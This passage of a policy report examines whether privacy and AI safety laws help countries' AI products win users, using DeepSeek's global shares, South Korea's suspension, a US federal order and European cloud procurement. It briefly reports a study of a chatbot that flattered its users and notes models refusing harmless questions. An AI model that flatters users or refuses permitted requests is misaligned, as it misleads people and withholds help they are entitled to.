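Microsoft's figure of 89 percent for DeepSeek's share in China looks too high, because it would leave 11 percent for every other assistant, including ByteDance's popular Doubao. Other measures show DeepSeek losing ground in the same year. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which put DeepSeek's usage rate at 7.2 percent early in 2025 and about 3 percent by July. The data company QuestMobile recorded a fall in DeepSeek's average monthly downloads from 81 million in the first quarter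 to roughly 23 million. Complaints about quality and a delayed new model accompanied the decline. These figures can't replace Microsoft's because they measure different things, but the 89 percent probably reflects the products and devices that Microsoft can see. The figure is safer to read as evidence that Chinese users rely on Chinese assistants than as DeepSeek's exact share.

Market share also doesn't measure how many people use AI. Microsoft estimates that about 14 percent of working-age people in the Global South used it in late 2025. If Ethiopia matched that average, which is a generous assumption, an 18 percent share would be about 2.5 percent of its working-age population.

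Christakis and Raj also cite a 960 percent rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models in the nine months after it released R1, the model that made it famous. They take this as a sign that regulators did not slow the company's growth worldwide. The figure counts downloads of open model weights from Hugging Face, mostly by developers. Regulators in Rome, Seoul and Berlin had acted against DeepSeek's chatbot, so the rise in model downloads does not show whether they succeeded.

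### What could explain the map

The six highest shares are all in countries where American services are restricted or absent. No other factor fits the top of the table so well. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia between early 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. We would expect this if a capable free service had reached people who previously had few good options, although other assistants may have contributed.

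Availability does not fully explain DeepSeek's share of use. Its share in Russia is less than half, so most Russian users must rely on other services, such as domestic assistants or ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Its shares in Iran and Syria are only a few percentage points above its share in Ethiopia. Even in Africa, where Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher than in other regions, the reported shares are 11 to 18 percent. Most African AI users therefore chose another service, probably an American one.

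The effect of price is harder to assess. DeepSeek's chatbot requires no subscription or credit card, as Microsoft emphasises, but ChatGPT also has a free version, so price cannot be the main reason an occasional user would prefer DeepSeek. Price matters more to heavy users and to firms that build products on a model. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think-tank Imani was describing such firms when he told reporters that Africans who cannot afford expensive systems have to choose between Meta's Llama models and Chinese ones.

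Some people use DeepSeek without having chosen it over other apps. Christakis and Raj report that it comes preloaded on, or built into, some Chinese smartphones, including Huawei devices, and Huawei has promoted it through African telecoms companies. Replacing an assistant that came with a phone takes effort, so many owners probably keep using it. Microsoft's records are least likely to include these users, so pre-installation may matter more than Microsoft's map shows.

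Privacy concerns cannot explain DeepSeek's high shares in Cuba and Belarus, because most people there had no American or European alternative with data protections. They could explain its low shares in Europe and the United States, where people heard repeated warnings about Chinese servers and many say they would use a Chinese model only if it were hosted elsewhere. But DeepSeek was also competing with well-established services in those countries when the warnings came, so either privacy concerns or competition could explain its low shares there.

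Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's low Western share at least partly to regulation. The share is low in Germany, where the app stayed in the stores, and in the United States, where a federal order of October 2026 covers only government equipment (Kitson 2026, *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*). Formal restrictions on consumers therefore can't have been necessary to keep it low. If regulators reduced use in those countries, they did so through publicity. Warnings, investigations and bans on government phones may have made DeepSeek seem risky to people who were free to use it.

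Microsoft gives a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's low use in South Korea and Israel, that existing services already met people's needs. Israel is the more informative case because DeepSeek's uptake was just as low there without a suspension like South Korea's.

### South Korea's users before and after the suspension

South Korea is the best place to check the timing because local analytics companies published daily estimates. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* cites one company's estimate that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million users in the fourth week of January 2025, second only to ChatGPT. The table combines figures from Bloomingbit and Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads*.

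| Date in 2025 | New DeepSeek installs | New ChatGPT installs | ChatGPT daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 171,257 | 30,971 | 605,574 |
| 4 February | 20,452 | 26,985 | 739,957 |
| 16 February | | | 760,766 |
| 17 February | Suspended | | 829,459 |

New installs of DeepSeek fell by 88 percent in the week to 4 February, eleven days before the suspension. They had already dropped by 80 percent on 1 February, before the interior ministry issued its advice about the app on the 4th. Early privacy news could have ended the rush to install it, since the commission had sent its questions on 31 January. Fading curiosity is at least as likely, because an app that everyone hears about in one week tends to get most of its installs then.

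ChatGPT's 9 percent rise from Sunday 16 February to Monday 17 February, which Asia Business Daily presents as a gain from the suspension, may reflect the start of the working week, since people use ChatGPT for work and study. The earlier comparison has a similar flaw, because 28 January fell in the Lunar New Year holiday and 4 February was an ordinary Tuesday. Weekly figures are better, as they smooth out differences between weekdays and weekends. According to DT Next's *Weekly ChatGPT users surpass 2 mn in South Korea for 1st time*, ChatGPT had about 1.5 million weekly users at the start of the year, 1.80 million in the last week of January, 2.03 million in the first week of February and 2.09 million soon afterwards. Most of the rise happened while Koreans could still download DeepSeek, and it began while DeepSeek was growing too. The two services may have gained from the same burst of interest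 in AI.

By November ChatGPT was far ahead. Asia Business Daily's *Koreans' Favorite Generative AI Apps* (2025) reports an estimated 21.62 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 1.84 million for the American search assistant Perplexity, 1.80 million for the Korean assistant A.Dot and 1.62 million for Wrtn's app. DeepSeek was not in the top four, more than six months after its return. These estimates come from a different company than the weekly figures from February, so the two sets cannot be compared.

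The timing of the suspension could still have done DeepSeek lasting damage. New users could not install its app until 28 April, and the craze for ChatGPT's images and the better Korean-language model, which both helped to raise AI use in South Korea, arrived that same month. People who have settled on one service tend to stay with it. However, DeepSeek would probably have gained little from a craze about a feature it did not offer.

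DeepSeek's return to South Korea is also a small test of whether data protection guarantees attract users. From 28 April, Koreans could download an app that a regulator had inspected, with a Korean privacy policy and the right to refuse the use of their data for training. The model was much the same as in February, but the app's protections were better. If enforceable guarantees strongly attracted users, DeepSeek should have regained some of its early popularity, but it evidently did not regain much. Other factors may explain this, since ChatGPT was improving quickly and operated under the same Korean law, and DeepSeek was also losing users in China, where no regulator had suspended it.

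### Measuring the effect of a ban

The interruption of ChatGPT in Italy gives a cleaner estimate of a ban's effect because OpenAI blocked users there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in Italy compared with a synthetic control built from other countries, evidently because many people wanted to keep using ChatGPT.

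The study covers professional programmers, who know how to get around a block and who lose money without the tool. Other users, such as retired teachers, might have waited for the service to come back or given up. Output recovered, but some programmers may have switched to another tool or relearned how to work without one instead of finding another way into ChatGPT.

A similar study of DeepSeek would compare its use in Italy with its use in Spain and Germany, before and after the app disappeared from Italian app stores around 29 January 2025. But the app was then only two weeks old and its use was rising steeply everywhere, so a small difference in when it became popular in each country could look like an effect of the withdrawal. The website also stayed open, so any estimate would measure the effect of losing the app, not the service. A study of South Korea would have the same problem, though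 the data would cover a slightly longer period.

Total AI use can at least show whether Italians were left without an alternative. According to Microsoft, the share of working-age people who used AI rose by 4.4 points in Italy between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, from 25.8 to 30.2 percent, compared with 4.5 points in Spain and 4.6 in Germany. We would expect such similar growth if DeepSeek was a minor service that people could easily replace or still reach through a browser. But the comparison starts after the withdrawal, so it would miss any immediate loss that persisted.

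### Did European enforcement help American firms?

Christakis and Raj argue that European regulators, by acting against a Chinese competitor, cleared space for American platforms instead of advancing Europe's own technology. They give no figures for users who switched, but a simple calculation shows what the claim would require. In the logit model described earlier, people who lose one option divide themselves among the others in proportion to those options' shares. If DeepSeek has share *s*<sub>D</sub> and disappears, another group of firms with share *s*<sub>i</sub> gains

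*gain* = *s*<sub>D</sub> × *s*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *s*<sub>D</sub>)

Suppose, for illustration, that American assistants hold 80 percent of a European market, European ones 15 percent and DeepSeek 5 percent. If enforcement removed DeepSeek and its users moved to the other services in proportion to their shares, the American share would rise by 4.2 points and the European share by 0.8. American firms would gain over five times as many users as European ones, but both groups would grow by 5.3 percent, so the balance between them would not change.

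Real users might not divide so evenly. People who picked DeepSeek because it was free and good at reasoning would probably switch to ChatGPT, while those who picked it to avoid American companies might try Mistral's Le Chat. Others could use DeepSeek's own model through a European host, which none of these regulators forbade.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that enforcement removed DeepSeek. The website stayed open in Italy and the app stayed up in Germany, so regulators can have given American firms at most the users put off by the warnings and the missing Italian app. That number depends on how popular DeepSeek would have become otherwise. The United States had no equivalent of the GDPR investigations, and people there still mostly stayed with American services, which suggests that DeepSeek would have remained small in Europe as well. The comparison is imperfect, because American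 politicians were also hostile to DeepSeek.

The rules also applied to European firms. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that AGCM required similar promises about false answers from Mistral and from the Turkish operator of Nova AI. Such duties cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost OpenAI or Google. If regulation favours American firms in Europe, it more plausibly does so through these costs to their European rivals than through the few users DeepSeek lost.

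## Firms and governments as buyers

Data law should have more influence on organisations than on individual users. Lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department at a hospital can each block an AI system, while a person can install DeepSeek's app in a minute without asking anyone.

### What an organisation stands to lose

The teacher in Lisbon takes the risk herself when she types her diagnosis into a chatbot, but if her clinic enters her medical record, the clinic must answer for the transfer under the GDPR and can be fined. Article 28 allows the clinic to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a written contract that lets it audit them. The lemons problem also affects the clinic less than its patients, because the clinic can read the contract, demand an audit and sue.

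Firms also have secrets that no privacy law covers. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices after employees uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). Source code is not personal data, so the GDPR does not protect it. Samsung needed either a supplier bound by contract to keep the code confidential or a model it could run itself. A strict privacy statute gives a country no special advantage in supplying either.

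Public buyers can go further and exclude a supplier by rule, so one decision changes which AI thousands of employees use, whatever they would have picked. But organisations have a reason to care less about privacy than individuals do, because they pay for the model while much of the harm from a leak falls on their patients and customers.

### Chinese firms that waited for a Chinese model

In the study of Chinese listed companies by Jiang, Gao and colleagues, firms that emphasised data tended to wait for DeepSeek and to use foreign models only for low-risk tasks, which seems to show the influence of data law. According to CUHK Business School, the researchers do not think cost explains the reluctance to use foreign models, although DeepSeek is much cheaper than ChatGPT. Investors in these exchanges also recognised that relying on domestic models could put a firm at a competitive disadvantage.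 Jiang considers the quality gap between domestic and foreign models small for most business uses.

The firms may have been obeying the law, protecting their secrets or showing loyalty to the state. The legal explanation has a solid basis, since the Personal Information Protection Law makes some firms store personal data in China. But China's three main data laws were all in force before the study's first month, January 2022, so the study can't compare firms' behavior before and after the laws. A better test would compare firms before and after March 2024, when Chinese regulators exempted many smaller transfers from the rules on sending data abroad. If the law was deterring firms from using foreign models, those that benefited from the exemption should have become more willing to use them.

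Concern for customers' privacy fits the evidence less well. Firms did use foreign models for low-risk tasks, including customer service, even though customers share their names, addresses and complaints there. The firms were probably more worried about their own commercial data, or about data the state considers sensitive.

Political caution is also hard to rule out, because the study draws on questions and answers posted on public platforms, where Zhao notes that the stock exchanges must approve the questions. Regulators and state shareholders can therefore see when a company admits to using American AI. Share prices rose most clearly for AI adopters in strategic sectors, where government favour matters most. The state was also pushing out foreign technology that had little to do with AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes how domestic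 products have replaced Western IT equipment, iPhones and Microsoft operating systems across China.

Baidu's chatbot Ernie and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had been available in China since 2023, but many firms still waited. They seem to have wanted a model that was both Chinese and good.

Once DeepSeek was available, many Chinese companies deployed it quickly, or said they had. Zhao used the same kind of platform to ask 925 of them whether they had deployed it, posting nine in ten of the questions in March 2025. Nearly all of them answered. About 23 percent said they had already deployed it and 32 percent said they planned to, slightly more often for internal management than for products or services. Some may have counted a small trial as deployment, and investors were rewarding companies that said they had deployed it.

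Law and politics together explain this pattern better than a preference for privacy does. The study shows that a state can steer its own firms towards domestic suppliers, but not that those suppliers become more attractive to firms elsewhere, which matters to a government that hopes to export AI.

### Where the data goes when the weights are open

Chinese firms could get a Chinese model and local control together. Open weights let a foreign firm choose a Chinese model and decide separately who handles its data. A German bank that wants to use DeepSeek can send its requests to DeepSeek's servers in China, rent the model from an American or European cloud company, or download the weights and run them in its own data centre. If it runs the model in its own data centre, no outside company sees its data, but the bank must pay for the machines, keep them secure and correct the model's faults.

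Zhao's figures give a rough price for this control. The specialised chips needed to run a compressed version of the full R1 model cost about $100,000 to $120,000. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. For $110,000 a firm could buy about 1.8 billion output tokens from OpenAI or about 50 billion from DeepSeek. This comparison leaves out electricity, staff and the charge for input.

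A heavy user of OpenAI's model could have saved money by hosting DeepSeek's model itself, which would also have kept its data secret. For a firm that would otherwise have bought directly from DeepSeek, self-hosting cost more unless its use was enormous, so it had to value secrecy enough to pay the difference. Renting DeepSeek's model from Microsoft's cloud was a middle option. It cost around a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's model and kept the data away from China, though American disclosure orders could still reach it.

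Self-hosting weakens the case for strict law as a selling point. A Kenyan bank that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not need to trust Chinese law. Choosing a European model would not make its data more secret, because neither developer would handle the data. The organisations that care most about secrecy are also the most likely to host a model themselves, so they may be the hardest to attract with a legal guarantee. Small firms and public offices without technical staff still depend on an outside host, so the host's legal duties matter to them.

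### What investors expected from an open model

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Zhao uses the release as a natural experiment. If fear of exposing secrets had kept companies from using AI, a strong model they could run privately should have raised the value of the companies with the most secrets to protect.

The study covers 3,474 listed American firms, excluding AI developers and the makers of their hardware. Zhao counted 733 of them as exposed to generative AI because their managers had mentioned it at least once in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024. Zhao then calculated each firm's abnormal return from 21 to 28 January, the part of its share price change that general market movements do not explain. Exposed firms gained about 1.2 percent more than the others and kept outperforming over the following month.

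The gain was larger for firms that operate in crowded markets, spend heavily on research, or hold many customers' data because they sell business or personal services. Zhao takes this as a sign that open models ease worries about secrecy. The gain was also larger for small, young and cash-poor firms, as we would expect if open models save money.

The secrecy and cost explanations overlap more than the separate tests suggest. The business services group includes much of the software industry, which saves money directly when AI gets cheaper, and young firms that spend heavily on research are often short of cash. Some of the benefit attributed to secrecy may therefore come from lower prices.

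Other events could have moved the shares. On 21 January President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which could have raised the value of any firm linked to AI. The result holds in a shorter window that starts on 24 January, so Stargate is probably not the whole explanation. During the same days investors were selling shares in AI developers and chip suppliers, whose abnormal returns averaged −4.6 percent, and some of that money probably moved into firms that use AI. Shares in similar companies also rise and fall together, so 733 firms provide less evidence than 733 independent cases would. Comparing firms within industries reduces this problem but does not remove it.

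Zhao multiplies the 1.2 percent by the exposed firms' combined value of $16.7 trillion and estimates a gain of about $200 billion. That is probably too high, because the effect was weaker for larger firms, and the largest make up most of the combined value.

Managers acted on some of the enthusiasm. Exposed firms were more likely to tell investors that they had adopted or would adopt DeepSeek or a similar open model, and to include DeepSeek in code they published. If investors were right about secrecy, they saw value for American firms in a model from a country whose data laws Americans distrust. The licence to download the model made it safer to use, and no data protection law required DeepSeek to grant that licence.

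### American companies on Chinese models

By 2026 the main attraction of Chinese AI was price. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026) describes Lindy.ai, a San Francisco company whose AI assistant manages people's email and meetings. Lindy had relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, and by mid-2026 it was paying Anthropic more than the combined salaries of over two dozen employees. It moved to DeepSeek-V4, released in April, and cut the cost of running its assistant to a tenth. Its founder, Flo Crivello, called this "a very, very simple business decision".

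Lindy's product resembles Smart-Scan, the imaginary email assistant in the experiment on server location. Lindy chose the model for its customers. Li does not say where Lindy runs it, but if it runs on American machines, the customers' email may be no more exposed than before. Either way, customers cannot act on a preference about the model if they never learn which one processes their email.

Li's article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an interest in such stories, but its figures come from American companies. Ramp, which manages spending for more than 50,000 businesses, listed DeepSeek among its fastest-growing software suppliers in June 2026. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from about 9 percent in January to 18 percent in June.

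DeepSeek's share of tokens is larger than its share of customers or revenue would be, because developers send bulk work to cheap models. If every rival token cost ten times as much, DeepSeek's 18 percent of tokens would be about 2 percent of spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices, so its data is a poor guide to what banks and hospitals use.

Ramp's figure is more relevant to privacy. Firms that download the weights, or rent the model from Microsoft, pay DeepSeek nothing, so the firms that Ramp saw paying DeepSeek were probably using its own service, which stores data in China. There may have been few of them, since a supplier can grow fast from a low base. But some American businesses evidently chose the least protected way to use the model when safer ones were available. More than half of the Americans in the Artificial Analysis survey had ruled out doing so.

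The news site Axios also reported that American companies were turning to Chinese open models because they were cheaper and about as good, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). Privacy was not among the reasons given. It may still have limited how companies used the models, for instance if they kept Chinese models away from their most sensitive work, as Chinese companies did with American ones.

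### The American order against DeepSeek

American governments began by restricting the DeepSeek app. In February 2025 New York banned it from state devices and networks over fears of foreign surveillance and censorship, and Virginia followed a day later, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas had already restricted it. A federal provision summarised by AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bars the app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

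The order that the Department of Homeland Security published in October 2026 goes much further. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those companies' products from government systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated 24 July, almost three months before the public learned of it. Agencies can apply for exceptions, for example if they cannot carry out a critical function without the product.

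Most of the stated reasons for the order concern where data goes. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can access private companies' systems. The company collects personal details when people create accounts, and officials' prompts could reveal useful intelligence. None of this applies to a copy of the model running on an American server. The only stated reason that would apply is that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses. The table compares what the order bars with where the data goes.

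| Use | Do prompts reach China? | Does the order bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency uses DeepSeek's own app | Yes | Yes |
| A civilian agency runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server | No | Yes |
| A contractor supplies an agency with a product built on DeepSeek | Depends on the host | Yes |
| The same contractor uses DeepSeek only for private customers | Depends on the host | No |
| A start-up with no federal work uses DeepSeek's own service | Yes | No |
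| A civilian agency runs Alibaba's Qwen on an American server | No | No |

The order therefore applies because of the model's origin, even where the data is safe from China. But DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names (Johnson 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). A good data protection law in a supplier's home country may not protect it from exclusion either. An earlier order under the same statute excluded Acronis, a cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies' purchases, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Acronis is based in Switzerland, whose data protection the European Commission has formally recognised as adequate.

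The rule on third-party products will be hard to apply. DeepSeek has published smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the output of its R1 model. Other developers have built on these models, and a finished product may not show that it derives from them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking such products as a major challenge.

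Private companies feel the order mainly through federal contracts. According to Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, it binds prime contractors and subcontractors as well as agencies. The general rule for such orders, published on govinfo, does not cover other private systems or purchases. PilieroMazza explains that a contractor may not supply an excluded product or use one in performing the contract. A software company could keep DeepSeek in the version it sells to shops and remove it from the version it sells to the Treasury. But maintaining two versions costs money, so many companies may prefer to drop DeepSeek everywhere. This would work like the Brussels effect, with a purchasing rule in place of a privacy law.

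*Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) quotes experts who expect this effect on software firms and cloud providers. They made this forecast within a week of the order's publication, and the growth that Ramp and OpenRouter recorded came before the order. If the forecast is right, DeepSeek's share should fall after October among companies with federal customers, while start-ups like Lindy carry on as before.

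Start-ups have opposed wider restrictions. Li reports that in July 2026, 179 technology founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They argued that broad limits would raise costs and leave small firms dependent on a few large suppliers.

Diplomacy also shapes these decisions, independently of a company's data practices. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

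Governments also exclude domestic suppliers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nextgov, *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology*, 2026). The company had refused to drop safeguards on the use of its models, and said the government had also threatened to label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic was excluded even though it is an American company subject to American data law. A public buyer may want control over how it can use a model, which is separate from protecting the people whose data the model handles.

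### European demand for sovereign suppliers

European organisations have a legal reason to look for alternatives to American suppliers, because the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American providers hold in Europe. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 61 percent of technology executives in Western Europe expected geopolitical factors to increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers.

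European spending on cloud services had been shifting toward American providers for years. According to the market analysts Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, then stayed at about that level. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the growth. The GDPR applied for almost all of this period and gave European buyers a reason to check their suppliers, but they still bought mostly from American ones.

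These figures end before the survey began, so they do not contradict it. Executives may have changed their plans in 2025 because of the new American government. Large organisations also replace suppliers slowly, because contracts can last for years and moving software from one cloud to another is expensive. And a firm could "increase reliance" by moving its backups to a French host while keeping its main systems with Microsoft, which would barely change Microsoft's share.

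Some public bodies have changed how they buy software and cloud services. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein replaced Microsoft's email system with open-source software in 2025, covering about 40,000 accounts. In October that year the European Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, and scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law and their control over their supply chain. The tender is worth at most about €30 million a year, roughly 0.05 percent of the European cloud market, which Synergy put at €61 billion in 2024. Purchases like this can keep a small supplier in business and help it win other customers, but many more would have to follow before European providers' overall share rose noticeably.

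Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also adapted to the demand by selling "sovereign" services in Europe, with local storage and, in some versions, European staff or a European partner in charge. Lawyers disagree about whether these arrangements protect data from American legal orders. They may still be enough for a buyer that mainly needs to satisfy an auditor, and they let it keep its existing software. Strict European requirements can therefore change how American firms serve Europe without bringing European firms many new customers.

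Any gains for European companies are likely to go to hosting companies before AI developers. A ministry that worries about foreign access to its data can run a Chinese or American open-weight model on a European company's servers and meet the same legal requirements as with a model from Mistral. Only a buyer who cares where the model was made, as the US government did with DeepSeek, has a reason to insist on a European one.

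## Do safety-oriented rules make a country's AI more competitive?

European officials hope that strict rules will bring economic benefits beyond occasional government contracts. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes trustworthy AI as "pivotal for economic growth" and lists a single set of safety rules among Europe's strengths.

The most important of these rules are in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It covers AI in general, not only AI that uses personal data. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most other AI faces no new requirements. A separate chapter has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

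According to the Commission's announcement of the plan, *Commission sets course for Europe's AI leadership* (2025), the Act "raises citizens' trust in technology" and gives investors legal certainty. Robin Berjon, a technologist who advises on digital policy, similarly argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness requires good regulation, because firms invest where they know what rules will apply. These claims are mostly about Europeans using more AI at home. The claim that people in other countries will choose European AI goes further and needs more evidence.

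Opponents see strict rules as a burden. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* reported the speech with approval. Vance also told the EU that its rules had made it late to the AI race, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Some European companies share the worry. In a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng (2026) describe a July 2025 open letter in which Airbus, Mistral and others asked for a two-year delay to key parts of the EU's AI Act.

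Strict rules can win a country foreign customers only if the rules make products safer, foreign users notice, and those users change what they choose as a result. The users who switch must then go to the country's own firms, and those firms must gain more than the rules cost them.

### Whether the rules make AI safer

It is too early to judge whether the AI laws affect competitiveness. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Most leading American developers are based in California or do business there, so SB 53 leaves few unregulated American rivals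 for comparison. A law less than a year old can hardly have changed which AI people in Kenya use, and new models released in the same months would hide a small effect.

The delay in Europe has a technical cause as well as a political one. The AI Act requires measures to be "appropriate" or "effective" and leaves technical standards to define those words. Yu and Shu report that the Commission asked two European standards bodies in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025, and that by August 2024 a working group's chair had confirmed an eight-month delay. Without the standards, neither a firm nor its customers can easily tell how much safety the law requires.

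Companies can also make safer models without a law requiring it. In the American government's 2025 tests, American models resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, although the United States had no general AI safety law and China already regulated chatbots. The American government had an interest in the result and may have overstated the gap, but stricter American rules can't explain it.

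Privacy law has a longer record, which suggests that rules can improve products when regulators put pressure on companies. Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to provide clearer notices and an opt-out within weeks. However, the fall in tracking after the GDPR partly reversed.

### Whether users notice and respond

Few foreign users seem to know much about another country's AI rules. In Pew's survey, many Kenyans who had heard nothing about AI still gave an opinion on the EU as its regulator. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that trust in AI consistently rises with familiarity and with how well people can understand a system's decisions. It also describes Nordic governments that use AI policy to build trust, with results that depend on context. If familiarity matters this much, trust will tend to favour the services people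 already use, most of which are American.

Even a clear message about safety may have a limited effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same chatbot, which tended to flatter its users. Some saw no label, while others saw a permanent banner above the chat. One version of the banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect of 0.15 standard deviations. But participants had no other chatbot to use, so the experiment could not show whether a warning would make people switch.

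*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) similarly tested "trustworthy", the word European officials favour. In the study, 478 people received guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and judged three scenarios. Using "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no significant difference to their judgements, though it led people to expect the technology to be easier to use and more benevolent. Both words are positive, so the study does not show how either compares with no label. The results suggest that "trustworthy" creates a warm impression more readily than it changes particular decisions.

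### From privacy to safety

Most of the evidence on users' choices concerns privacy and may not apply to AI safety in general. Some safety rules directly protect the person using the product. A duty to test medical AI for errors benefits the teacher in Lisbon, for example, and she may notice errors more easily than a leak. Accuracy labels helped people pick better systems in the experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues. Demand for this kind of safety could therefore be stronger than demand for privacy.

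Other rules protect strangers rather than the user. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophes, such as an attack that a criminal plans with a chatbot's help. The teacher gains almost nothing by choosing a model that refuses to help criminals, because the criminals will use another one. It may even annoy her if the model also refuses some of her harmless questions. Experiments on privacy therefore probably overstate how many customers these rules would attract.

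A law against catastrophic misuse of AI may be worth having even if it doesn't attract any customers to the country's AI products. A government that defends the law as an export strategy is relying on a weaker argument than the need to prevent that misuse.

### The week people deleted ChatGPT

A dispute in early 2026 gave consumers a clear reason to compare AI companies' positions on safeguards. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not loosen limits on military use of its model, Claude. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on Saturday, and some social media users urged people to drop ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

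The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that deletions of ChatGPT in the United States rose by 295 percent on Saturday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The table shows the daily changes in use and downloads.

| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
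| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Daily users worldwide, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

People use ChatGPT less at weekends, so its weekend losses look smaller when compared with the previous week. Its American daily audience was only about 2 percent below the level of a week earlier. Its mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If that ratio holds for daily users, ChatGPT's 3 percent worldwide gain on Monday added about 18 times as many users as Claude's 10 percent gain.

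Claude's American downloads that week, however, were roughly 20 times their January level, according to Similarweb figures in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). It also became the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany, Canada and Norway. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday, which is stronger evidence than downloads because people were paying.

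Politics and marketing also contributed. Some of the new users were probably objecting to President Trump or to military AI of any kind. Claude had already entered the American top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they don't show how many of the new users stayed. After TikTok's change of owner and WhatsApp's notice, most users came back or never left.

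The episode is good evidence that a safety dispute can quickly change which AI some consumers use when it leads the news, but poor evidence that strict laws help, since both companies were subject to the same American rules. Anthropic gained by resisting its own government, and a company in any country could do the same.

### Rules that travel without products

European rules reach far beyond Europe. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. The EU meets the first four: it has a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict rules, and it mostly regulates products for consumers, who do not move abroad to escape a rule. The fifth is that firms must find it hard or expensive to offer different versions in different places.

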